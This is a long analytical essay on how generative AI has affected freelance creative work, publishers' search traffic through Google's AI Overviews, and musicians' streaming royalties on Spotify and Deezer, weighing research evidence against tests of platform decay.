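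Translators were among the first to lose work. *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that translators' volume of work and earnings fell significantly after ChatGPT's release, while web developers' rose. The paper explains both results with an "inflection point" at which AI can do a job without the freelancer. Improvements in AI help freelancers before that point and harm them after it.

Later evidence fits that prediction, since *From Producing to Validating* (2026) lists coding alongside writing and image generation as the work where freelance demand has fallen most. It also cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers fared no better than others, and perhaps worse. This suggests that clients gave up on good writers and designers as well as poor ones.

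Short jobs seem the most vulnerable. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found that demand for writing and translation fell, most steeply for short-term work. A client risks little by trying AI on a single product description, but a long project requires someone to keep track of what the client wants.

All these estimates depend on AI not having affected the comparison group. A client who saves $500 on a copywriter may spend it on a video editor. Video jobs then rise because of AI, the gap between the two kinds of work widens, and the method overstates how much work freelancers have lost in total. The estimate for writers alone would also be too large, because it would count the growth in video work as a loss for writers.

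*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent figures. It compares more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with jobs posted on Upwork. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the results. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, content-writing jobs fell at more than twice the rate of all jobs on the site. A year later, their share of postings had fallen from about 1.8% to 1.3%. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations.

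Visual work held up better. Video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the site between 2023 and 2025, and rose again in 2026 to 10% of postings. Graphic, editorial and presentation design fell only from 10.6% to 10.5% in the latest year. But total postings had been shrinking, so a steady share can still mean fewer jobs.

Chin and colleagues also sorted 63 kinds of work by how common they were in ChatGPT relative to Upwork. For 43 of them, the changes on Upwork were consistent with ChatGPT replacing freelancers, as work relatively common in ChatGPT became less common on Upwork and other work became more common. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern. The researchers don't claim that AI caused these changes, and their data don't show whether a client who stopped hiring a writer had turned to ChatGPT or had stopped commissioning blog posts.

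Some displaced freelancers find other work. Upwork data show those most exposed to AI moving out of their old fields and bidding for more valuable contracts, though people with specialised skills find this harder. Others now correct what AI produces. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a Guardian report that listings for this work have risen by 87%, though the rise may have started from a very small number, and that freelancers complain of low offers. A writer who used to draft articles and now corrects generated ones for less money is close to what Doctorow calls a reverse centaur.

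Artists' accounts are bleaker than the Upwork figures for design. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed 378 verified professionals, who overwhelmingly described harm to their workplaces, including added stress and fewer job opportunities. Some also felt pressure from clients, bosses or colleagues to use AI. Most strongly opposed the technology, which may have biased their answers, and the survey had no comparison group. Still, artists can report the reasons clients gave for leaving, which are missing from counts of job postings.

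### What employers say

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their own firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, according to Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*.

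The executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues report that, on average, executives predict it will raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Firms' predictions vary widely, with roughly 60% expecting no effect and about 5% expecting a negative effect of more than 5%, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

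A second survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), also found little evidence that AI would soon reduce total employment. Larger companies expected to cut staff because of AI, while smaller ones expected to add a few jobs. Because big companies' layoffs make the news, the public may hear mostly about the employers that are cutting.

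Neither survey is about creative work. Film, sound, broadcasting and print publishing together provide well under 1% of American jobs, so even if every firm in those industries had replaced staff with AI, nine in ten executives across the economy could still truthfully report no effect. The surveys are better evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass layoffs across the economy. They also give little support to the idea that so-so automation, which cuts jobs even where it barely raises productivity, is happening on a large scale.

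Companies that announce layoffs have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in them. Becoming more efficient sounds better to investors than having hired too many people or losing sales, and it fits the story of growth that Doctorow thinks executives need. The benefit to share prices may be small. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, found that the average share price reaction to layoffs tied to AI was close to zero, according to Tangermann. Citing AI may still have helped managers, because the same layoffs might have pushed the price down if the company had blamed weak sales. Comparing these layoffs with similar ones that companies explained differently would help to test this.

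Politano observes that media companies keep quiet about AI to avoid a public backlash and, more importantly for their income, to protect their copyrights. If a studio announced that it had generated a film with AI, others could question whether it owned the result. Companies outside the media have less reason to worry about this, so their layoff announcements probably overstate AI's role, while those of studios and publishers probably understate it. Disputes over AI's role in the layoffs at Microsoft's game studios and the loss of contractors at Duolingo depend partly on such motives.

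Employers' statements about layoffs don't capture lost freelance work. A magazine that stops commissioning illustrations dismisses no one and may truthfully tell a survey that AI has not affected its employment. The studies of freelance marketplaces are therefore more useful for judging how AI has affected creative work, and they point to a real loss of writing and translation jobs. The case that AI caused most of the losses in Hollywood and newspapers is weak.

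### From lost jobs to platform decay

Even a definitive count of the jobs AI has replaced would measure only displacement, not whether the work got worse or whether anyone was locked in.

Upwork passes the first of the five tests because it is a platform connecting clients with freelancers. But a copywriter who loses work there to ChatGPT loses it because the client was free to go elsewhere, not because Upwork raised its fees or hid the copywriter's profile. That is nearly the opposite of lock-in, and Upwork may lose its commission as well.

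## Google's AI answers and the publishers they draw on

Publishers can't leave Google as easily as clients can leave Upwork, because many depend on its search engine for readers. Google's AI Overviews, generated answers near the top of the results page, draw on publishers' websites and often make visiting those sites unnecessary. Google made the Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024. In 2025 it added AI Mode, a conversational version of search that gives longer answers.

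### What the American court found

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, mainly by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default on phones and browsers. He considered Google's search engine the best in the industry, but he also cited a 2020 internal study which found that Google could make it much worse without losing search revenue. The study is evidence that Google had the power to let quality fall, but it doesn't show that Google did so.

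In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but let it keep paying for default placement. None of this gave publishers a way to stay in search while keeping their pages out of AI answers.

Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeal court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google argues that competing on the merits is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

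### A page in return for a visit

Most publishers let Google copy their pages without payment, and in return Google sends them readers. A publisher can show those readers adverts, sell them subscriptions or hope they come back.

When someone searches for how to remove a wine stain, ordinary search gives them a list of pages, and they usually have to open one to get the answer. For an AI Overview, Google's software retrieves several such pages, writes an answer from them and adds links. If the answer is good enough, the person opens none of the pages, and the sites earn nothing from that search. However, the links could also bring a site visitors it would not otherwise have had, so the effect on publishers has to be measured.

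### How many visits publishers lose

The Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

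This comparison can't establish cause. Google shows AI Overviews more often when people type full questions, and some of those questions may need fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the wording and length of each search and for each person's habits, but other differences may still explain some of it. They also collected the results pages in April, after the browsing took place, so they may have misclassified some searches.

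Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with these problems with a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The table covers only searches for which Google produced an AI Overview.

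| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to outside websites per 100 searches | 38 | 61 |
| Searches that led to no outside visit | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on adverts per 100 searches | 2 | 2 |

AI Overviews therefore reduced visits by about 38% when they appeared. On other searches the two groups behaved almost identically, which is evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Nearly all the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page.

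The loss across all searches is smaller because overviews appeared in only about 42% of them. The rest led to about 63 visits per 100 searches. On average, 100 searches therefore produced about 53 visits when overviews were available and 62 when they were not, a fall of roughly 16%. The fall would be larger if Google showed overviews more often. The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the figures may differ for phones.

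Wikipedia appears to have lost less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions before and after May 2024. The German versions served as a baseline because Google had not yet made AI Overviews standard in Germany. Average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles, from 4,222 to 3,559 per article, and by 10.8% for the German versions. The English articles therefore received about 5.5% fewer visits than they would have if they had followed the German trend. A similar comparison with French versions gave a loss of 4.8%. An earlier version of the study put the loss at about 15%, a figure other papers still cite.

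These estimates understate the effect on Americans, who account for only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic. If all the lost visits were from Americans, their visits fell by 12% to 14%.

More than two-thirds of the English decline also occurred in German, so AI Overviews probably did not cause most of it. Publishers who blame Google for all their lost traffic may similarly be overestimating its effect. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) mentions the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. AI answers may have caused much of the damage in both cases, but neither account includes a comparison with similar sites that AI answers did not affect.

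### Google's account of the traffic

Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites had stayed fairly stable over the previous year. Reid also said that click quality had risen, meaning that people were less likely to go straight back to the search page.

Total visits can stay stable even if each search leads to fewer of them, because people may search more. If 100 searches used to produce 60 visits, 120 searches that average half a visit each will still produce 60. In Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment, however, people who saw AI Overviews did not search more often than people who didn't. This result doesn't support Google's explanation, though two weeks may be too short for habits to change.

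The experiment is also evidence against the claim about quality. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that people who saw overviews spent no longer on the sites they visited and were no less likely to leave quickly.

Even if Google's click total is right, some sites may gain while others lose. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments on Reddit after AI Overviews began sending people there. AI Overviews often cite Reddit, which has a data-sharing agreement with Google. Google could help settle the dispute by publishing click totals for different kinds of website.

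### Why refusing is difficult

Google can use a publisher's page for AI training or for grounding. In training, it uses the text to build or adjust a model before anyone asks a question. In grounding, it retrieves the page when someone searches and bases the answer on it. A publisher may object to one use and accept the other, but Google's controls don't fully separate the two.

| Control | What it withholds | Main drawback |
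|---|---|---|
| "Noindex" tag | The page, from search and its AI answers | Google sends the page no search visitors |
| "Nosnippet" tag | The page's text, from previews and AI answers | The ordinary result loses its preview too |
| Google-Extended | Content, from AI training and grounding outside search | AI Overviews and AI Mode can still use it |
| Search Console setting, new in 2026 | The site, from AI answers in search | It does not cover AI training |

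In 2025 publishers had only the first three controls, so they could not leave AI Overviews without also damaging their ordinary search results. The change in 2026 came largely from Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had designated Google in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in search. That status allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, issued on 3 June 2026, requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI without ranking them lower in ordinary search results. Google began testing a setting for this in Britain that week. It had released the setting worldwide by 31 August, according to Schwartz's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (2026). Sites stay in AI answers unless they opt out, and each must make a single choice for its whole property,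 according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

Beyond the setting, the British rules require Google to let publishers withhold individual pages, which Google said would take nine months to arrange. It had objected that this would mean constantly re-reading websites, but the CMA saw no evidence of that. Google must also let publishers keep their pages out of future training of the models that write search answers, though it need not remove what it has already used. It may still use withheld pages that turn up in open-source datasets.

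Google warned that separate controls for training and grounding outside search would allow "free-riding", because a publisher could accept the traffic from AI answers while refusing to help build the models behind them. The CMA decided not to require separate controls. Publishers consider Google the free-rider, because it can use their work without having to send them readers.

A site that opts out of Google's AI answers may not win its readers back unless other sites opt out too. Suppose 1,000 people search for a recipe and one site ranks first in the ordinary results. The site gets 200 visits if Google shows no AI answer. If Google shows one, the site gets 130, with 120 from the ordinary result and 10 from a link in the answer. If only that site opts out, Google can still write an answer from other recipe sites, so the site keeps the 120 visits and loses the 10. If all the good recipe sites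 opted out, Google might have no answer worth showing, and the site could get its 200 visits back. Each site therefore has a reason to stay in, even though all of them might gain by leaving together.

The figures are invented, but Agarwal and Sen's data suggest the same conclusion. Links inside AI Overviews brought only about 8% of clicks, so Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out would restore much traffic. They also worry that opting out might eventually harm a site's ordinary search ranking. Google says in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it will not use the opt-out setting as a ranking signal.

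Publishers have also had to decide without good data. In June, Google introduced reports on how often a site appears in AI answers, but Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, pointed out that Google had not supplied the click figures a publisher would need. The British rules require detailed figures on how users engage with a publisher's content in AI answers.

### Lawsuits and investigations

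The education company Chegg sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, followed in September. Penske's central complaint is that Google uses its power over search to make publishers that want search traffic also supply material for its AI answers.

The click experiments help to show harm, but harm alone is not enough to win an antitrust case. Agarwal and Sen note that their study does not define a market or establish that Google illegally excluded anyone. The study may be more useful in copyright disputes over fair use, where market harm counts. A court would still have to decide whether the AI answer copied protected expression or only facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

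The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in 2025 into Google's use of publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and its use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI. The Commission was still investigating in June 2026, according to *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), on the Chinese trade site CBINEWS.

Britain has moved faster, but has not ordered Google to pay publishers. Some publishers told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that AI Overviews are too prominent for an opt-out to be a real choice, and asked it to speed up work on payment terms. The CMA expects the new controls to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and says it will consider further measures if needed. On 17 June it also ordered Google to rank results by objective criteria, including in AI features (CMA, *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026). In October it published responses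 to a separate proposal on users' choice of search engine (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026).

### Are readers worse off?

AI answers save people from opening several pages, but the experiment did not find that people placed much value on this. Participants with and without AI Overviews gave similar ratings to the ease of finding information and the quality of the results. Google says more than two billion people see AI Overviews, but it shows them by default, so the figure is poor evidence that people prefer them.

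Another 295 people in the experiment had all their searches sent to AI Mode. They were much more likely to drop out, and some installed other extensions to get around it. Many evidently did not want AI to replace the ordinary results page, though some may have just disliked the sudden change.

Readers can also give high satisfaction scores to answers with errors they don't notice. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews. They used another AI model to divide the answers into 98,020 factual claims and check them against the cited pages. Of these claims, 7.0% didn't appear on any cited page they could check, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% had sources that disagreed with one another.

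The 11% total includes some correct claims that came from live weather data, which had changed by the time the researchers checked, so it is not an error rate. Other claims in the total may have come from videos and social media posts, which the researchers did not collect. If those sources supported every doubtful claim that might have come from them, the total would fall to about 5%. Sources supported 95% of the claims in health answers, which was better than average.

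The sites that AI Overviews cited were also more credible than the first page of results as a whole, which often included social media, but slightly less credible than the top three ordinary results. Whether the overviews make a reader more likely to be misled depends on which pages the reader would otherwise have opened. Ordinary results can be wrong too, and the study did not compare their accuracy with that of the overviews.

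The greater danger for readers may come later, if publishers lose income and do less reporting. At least half the pages cited in AI Overviews carried display adverts, so their owners lose income when people don't visit. Suppose a local news site can investigate a polluted river for $10,000 and expects search visitors to bring in $12,000 from adverts. If visits fall by 16%, the site earns $10,080 and can still afford the work. If they fall by 38%, it earns $7,440 and has a reason not to start the investigation.

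Readers who preferred the AI answer would then lose the reporting it depended on. Xu and colleagues warn of a cycle in which poorer sources lead to poorer answers, but they did not measure whether publishers had produced less original work. Newspapers were also cutting jobs long before AI Overviews, so a future decline in reporting would not by itself prove that Google caused it.

### When only the suppliers lose

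Google stands between readers and publishers, and few publishers can afford to leave it. Publishers now get fewer visits in return for their pages, and the experiment shows that AI Overviews are a cause. The case therefore passes the first, third and fourth tests. Worse terms for suppliers alone are enough to meet the fourth.

The second test, lock-in, is harder to pass because a reader can open another search engine in seconds without losing contacts or purchases. Google's 2020 study suggests that people would stay even if search got much worse, but that could be due to habit and default settings rather than lock-in.

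The evidence on the fifth test is incomplete. AI was clearly the means, but the experiment found no increase in searches or advert clicks that would show Google gained, and AI answers cost money to produce. Google may still gain in the longer run if the answers stop people moving to ChatGPT, or as it puts more adverts in them.

Doctorow's third stage also requires users to be worse off. If readers do at least as well as before while publishers get less for their work, buyer power is a better description. The case would become full platform decay if the lost income led to worse reporting and readers still stayed with Google. Making it easier to switch search engines might protect readers, but it would do little for publishers if rival engines also answered questions without sending visitors to publishers' sites. Paying publishers for their work or making AI answers less prominent would address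 their loss more directly.

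## Spotify, Deezer and machine-made music

Google pays most publishers nothing for the pages behind its AI answers, but music-streaming services divide part of their income among the owners of the songs people play. AI-made songs can reduce musicians' income in two ways. Outsiders can upload them and collect royalties that would have gone to others, or the service can fill its own playlists with them if they cost it less than other music. Only the second directly raises the service's profit.

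### How services share out royalties

Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, about two-thirds of its music revenue, according to *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists* (2026) by Charlie Hellman, the company's head of music. The money goes to record labels, distributors and music publishers, who pay musicians under their own contracts. Spotify, Apple Music and several others use a "pro rata" model, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). A musician whose songs get 1% of all streams earns 1% of the royalty pool.

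Suppose a small service takes $900 a month in subscriptions, keeps $300 and puts $600 into the royalty pool. Its subscribers play songs 60,000 times that month, so each stream earns 1 cent. A pianist with 6,000 streams gets $60.

Someone then uploads generated songs and uses bots to play them 15,000 times. The same $600 is now split across 75,000 streams, so each earns 0.8 cents. The pianist gets $48, although as many people are listening as before.

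In the other case, the service makes a deal with a supplier of cheap piano music and puts the music in popular playlists, where it takes a quarter of every musician's streams without any bots. Those 15,000 streams would normally earn $150, but the supplier accepts $90 in return for the playlist placement, and the service keeps the other $60.

| | At first | Outsider's songs add 15,000 bot streams | Cheap songs replace 15,000 streams |
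|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist's royalties | $60 | $48 | $45 |
| Other musicians' royalties | $540 | $432 | $405 |
| Royalties for the new songs | $0 | $120 | $90 |
| Service keeps | $300 | $300 | $360 |

Musicians lose in both cases, but the service gains only from the cheap songs. If its contracts required it to return the discount to the pool, the other musicians would get the $60 instead.

A song that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool, so the number of AI songs on a service is a poor guide to what musicians have lost. When real subscribers choose to play AI songs, the total number of streams may not rise. Each stream would then still earn 1 cent, and the musicians those subscribers would otherwise have played would lose that income.

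### Cheap playlist music before generative AI

The music journalist Liz Pelly has reported on a real arrangement much like the cheap piano music example. In an interview with KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, she traced its origins to research from 2012, in which Spotify found that many users wanted to pick a mood and leave music on in the background rather than look for a particular artist. The following year, Spotify bought a playlist company and built playlists for moods and activities such as relaxing or concentrating.

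By 2017 Spotify had a programme called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies that commissioned stock music, the kind used in adverts and documentaries, accepted lower royalties for their tracks. In exchange, Spotify gave the tracks priority on its mood playlists, where they appeared under invented names with invented biographies. By 2023, according to KQED, these tracks made up more than 90% of the music on hundreds of playlists. The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024) summarises Pelly's article for Harper's Magazine, including an allegation that about 20 songwriters were behind more than 500 of these "artists". One of the playlists it names, Deep Focus, had over 4.5 million subscribers.

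Real musicians made this music. They got an upfront fee but rarely a share of the royalties, so a composer whose track became hugely popular might earn nothing more from it. Pelly found that most of Spotify's playlist editors disliked the arrangement, and the company eventually hired a new team to run it.

The arrangement resembles the attention rents in Amazon's search results. In both cases, a supplier gets a prominent place by letting the platform keep more money, but here it accepts a lower royalty instead of buying an advert.

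Spotify had answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2017. "We do not and have never created 'fake' artists," it said in a statement reprinted in The Fader's *Spotify Shuts Down Fraud Accusations In Newly Released Statement* (2017). It also said it paid royalties on every track and owned none of the rights. This answers the charge that Spotify made the music itself, but doesn't rule out paying a lower rate for music that other companies made, a practice Pelly later described.

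Spotify has since cited listeners' demand for background music and denied that it intends to replace independent musicians with anonymous tracks. The demand is probably real. Someone who plays piano music to fall asleep may not care who recorded it, but the pianist in the example still loses $15. Pelly gave KQED no royalty rates, and without them outsiders can't calculate how much Spotify saved.

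### Many uploads, few listeners

Generative AI has made it much easier for outsiders to collect royalties with bots. Someone can generate thousands of songs, upload them in bulk and pay for fake plays, as The Next Web (2026) explains. Spreading the plays over many songs makes each song look less suspicious. One American has pleaded guilty in such a case.

The best figures come from Deezer, a French rival of Spotify that has developed software to detect the traces that song generators such as Suno and Udio leave in a recording. In January 2025, AI songs made up about 10% of its daily uploads. The share rose to 34% that November and 44% in April 2026. In June it passed 50% on the busiest days, with about 90,000 AI songs arriving each day, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). These figures cover only songs that Deezer classes as fully AI-generated,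 so they exclude recordings made partly with AI.

However, AI songs accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue.

These figures suggest that people listening to AI songs account for less than 0.5% of all streams on Deezer. If AI songs get 3% of streams and bots account for 85% of those, genuine listening makes up 0.45% of all streams, or 0.15% if AI songs get only 1%. The estimate is rough because the listening figures are from 2026 and the fraud figures are from 2025.

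By the same arithmetic, fake plays of AI songs would make up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all streams, while fake plays of every kind made up 8%. At least two-thirds of the fraudulent streams were therefore probably of songs that Deezer did not classify as AI.

Deezer has also kept AI songs out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists since 2025, and it acknowledges that this drastically limits the songs' audience. The low listening figures therefore don't measure how many people would play AI songs if Deezer recommended them like other music.

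Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, and it says the overall effect on musicians' income is minimal. In the example, the pianist would get the full $60 again if the service caught all 15,000 fake plays. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI songs that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. Some rivals are stricter. Bandcamp bans AI music and Tidal pays no royalties on it, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026).

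This approach depends on accurate detection. Deezer says its software misses about two in every 1,000 AI songs, which at present would be 180 a day, and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made songs. New generators could raise both error rates.

Spotify has published less. It described listening to AI music in 2025 as "minimal" and said it wasn't meaningfully affecting human artists' income, according to ZME Science. SlopTracker, an outside group, estimates that 49 uploaders of AI music have taken about $2.5 million from real musicians, Tubefilter (2026) reports. That is about 0.02% of what Spotify paid out in 2025. The group's list may cover only a small part of the AI music on Spotify, but the estimate doesn't suggest that AI songs have yet taken a large share of payouts.

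### What the 75 million tracks were

In September 2025, Spotify announced that it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months. This is the most widely quoted figure about AI music on Spotify, and several reports misdescribe it. Spotify's examples of spam included mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to rank higher in searches and songs made artificially short to collect more royalties. It said AI had made all of these easier, but didn't say how many of the tracks were AI-generated.

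Many of the 75 million tracks were probably never available to listeners. Filters caught some of them before they went online, according to The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown*. Removing 75 million tracks in a year also works out to about 205,000 a day, while Hellman says over 100,000 new songs are released daily. Unless the true number of releases is far above 100,000, or Spotify also deleted a huge number of old tracks, much of the total must have been blocked uploads.

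In July 2026, TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) reported that Spotify had removed 75 million AI-generated tracks "in 2025 alone". Spotify repeated the figure on 20 October 2026, this time without saying what period it covered, as EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) pointed out. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, dated the removals to "earlier this year". The headline of Paul's Rolling Stone UK article, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (2026), left open the possibility that some of the songs were ordinary spam.

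Spotify was probably repeating its old number, since another year of removals should have pushed a running total well past 75 million. The figure is best read as a count of all kinds of spam, including some blocked before release, over the year to September 2025.

The October statement also included a new figure for 2026, during which Spotify had stopped recommending more than 50 million tracks that it considered spam or low-quality AI music, according to *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen* (Schlinger, 2026). The tracks may still be available through search. Most may never have had an audience, so the figure doesn't show that Spotify used to recommend them often.

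Spotify says it identifies such tracks by combining signals such as listener behaviour, upload patterns and other companies' detection software. It warns that detecting AI will get harder, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026).

A song also has to reach 1,000 streams before Spotify pays royalties on it. Schlinger reports Spotify's claim that songs that are probably AI-generated are ten times more likely to fall short. The rule makes it harder to profit from thousands of songs with a few plays each, but it also denies royalties to human musicians with very small audiences. It has been controversial since Spotify introduced it in 2024.

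### Labels for artists, not songs

In August 2026 Spotify announced a badge for "AI Personas", artist profiles that appear to show a person who doesn't exist. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, recalls that a fake band called the Velvet Sundown had drawn attention to the problem a year earlier, when its streams took off while its creators circulated AI-generated photographs of the musicians. By October, thousands of profiles had the badge. By default, Spotify leaves these artists out of its playlists and personal recommendations, though people who follow one may still get its songs.

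In practice, this changed Spotify's policy. A year earlier the company had said it treated all music equally, whatever tools people used to make it.

The badge describes the artist's public identity rather than the music. A real person who generates 1,000 songs and uploads them under their own name and photograph doesn't qualify for the badge, while a human composer who uses a realistic AI-generated face might. The invented artists of Perfect Fit Content may also avoid the badge, because real musicians made their music and their profiles need no photograph. Spotify has separate credits that show how musicians used AI in a song, but it relies on the musicians to disclose this.

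Some listeners are therefore still likely to be misled. 404 Media describes an act called Qajar Jazz, whose videos YouTube marks as AI-generated in the fine print. Spotify had no such notice, although two independent trackers identified the music as AI. Many commenters on the videos evidently thought the musicians were real.

### Spotify's own AI products

Spotify was preparing to sell its own AI music while it was limiting other people's. In May 2026 it announced a tool that will let paying subscribers make covers and remixes with generative AI for an extra charge. Universal Music Group, one of the largest record companies, licensed its recordings and songs for the tool, and the music publisher Kobalt later signed a similar deal. The tool will only use work by artists and songwriters who agree to take part. Spotify says they will earn a share of the tool's income on top of their usual royalties.

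Kołodziej (2026) objects in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion* that Spotify fights one kind of artificial music while making money from another. He argues that the remixes are also likely to favour already popular songs, which would make it harder for new musicians to attract attention.

Unlike spam, the remixes involve consent and payment, but these protect only the musicians who take part. Others could lose income. A subscriber who spends an hour a week playing with remixes of a famous song isn't listening to the pianist during that hour. The effect on the pianist's royalties would depend on whether Spotify pays for remixes from the extra charge alone or also from the ordinary pool. In its announcements, Spotify promises participants additional income but doesn't say which of these it will do.

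Spotify has other AI products, including AI DJ, a synthetic radio host that introduces recommended songs. These change how people find music without replacing the musicians. Pelly criticises Spotify's recommendations for favouring songs a listener is unlikely to skip, and people often tell her that the results have become more boring. They mostly complain about hearing familiar songs over and over, so AI-generated music can't be the main reason for their complaints.

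### What listeners want and what they have saved

Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries, 6,672 of whom used music-streaming services. Wendel (2026) published the results in November in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. Four in five respondents wanted labels on AI music, including songs that musicians had made with some help from AI. Among streaming users, 72% wanted to know when a service was recommending fully AI-generated songs, and 41% wanted to be able to filter them out. But 61% of them said they would listen to such a song at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% in 2025.

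People objected more to AI that replaces musicians than to AI that assists them. Some 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45% would accept the artist using AI to produce, mix or master one. In Brazil 61% thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 37% in the United States, where the share had fallen by 17 percentage points in a year.

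Deezer has a commercial interest in these answers. It sells its detection software to other companies, presents itself as the service that protects musicians from AI, and uses its press releases to tell readers how to move their music to Deezer. This doesn't make the survey wrong, and other research is consistent with it. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that Luminate, an entertainment data company, found listeners' interest in AI music was falling, especially among the young. But Deezer's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the survey's most striking result.

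Deezer reported that 74% of streaming users surveyed thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated songs, while 57% of people "actually do" have some. The second figure comes from Deezer's own records and describes a different group. More than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one AI song in their playlists.

If both figures applied to the same people, at least 31% of them would be mistaken, because 74% and 57% add up to 131%. The real proportion could be higher or lower, since people who move their playlists to another service may not be typical. For instance, they might save more music than most.

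One AI song is also enough to put someone in the 57%. If three in every 1,000 saved songs were AI-generated and spread at random, about 59% of people with 300 saved songs would have at least one. Deezer's result is therefore compatible with AI songs making up a tiny part of what people listen to. It shows that AI music has reached many listeners, probably without their noticing, but not that it has replaced much of the human music they play.

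Few people can recognise AI music by ear. In Deezer's 2025 survey, respondents heard two AI songs and one human one, and 97% failed to identify all three correctly. Guessing at random would give a failure rate of about 88%, so the AI songs may have misled people. Labels are therefore more useful, since listeners who object to AI music can't easily avoid it on their own.

### Who could leave, and who gained

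Both companies stand between musicians and listeners, so they pass the first of the five tests. Listeners can leave either of them fairly easily. Deezer offers a free tool that copies playlists, saved albums and artists from another service, and Spotify also invites people to import their playlists. Listeners who switch may lose some of the listening history behind their recommendations, but that is a much smaller loss than losing a library of audiobooks they have paid for.

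Musicians are more dependent, at least on Spotify, which accounts for roughly 30% of the world's income from recorded music. They can release songs on every service at once, so they don't have to choose between Spotify and Deezer. But little-known musicians pass the third test because, as Kołodziej points out, leaving Spotify mostly makes them harder to find. Someone who hears about a song and can't find it on Spotify will give up.

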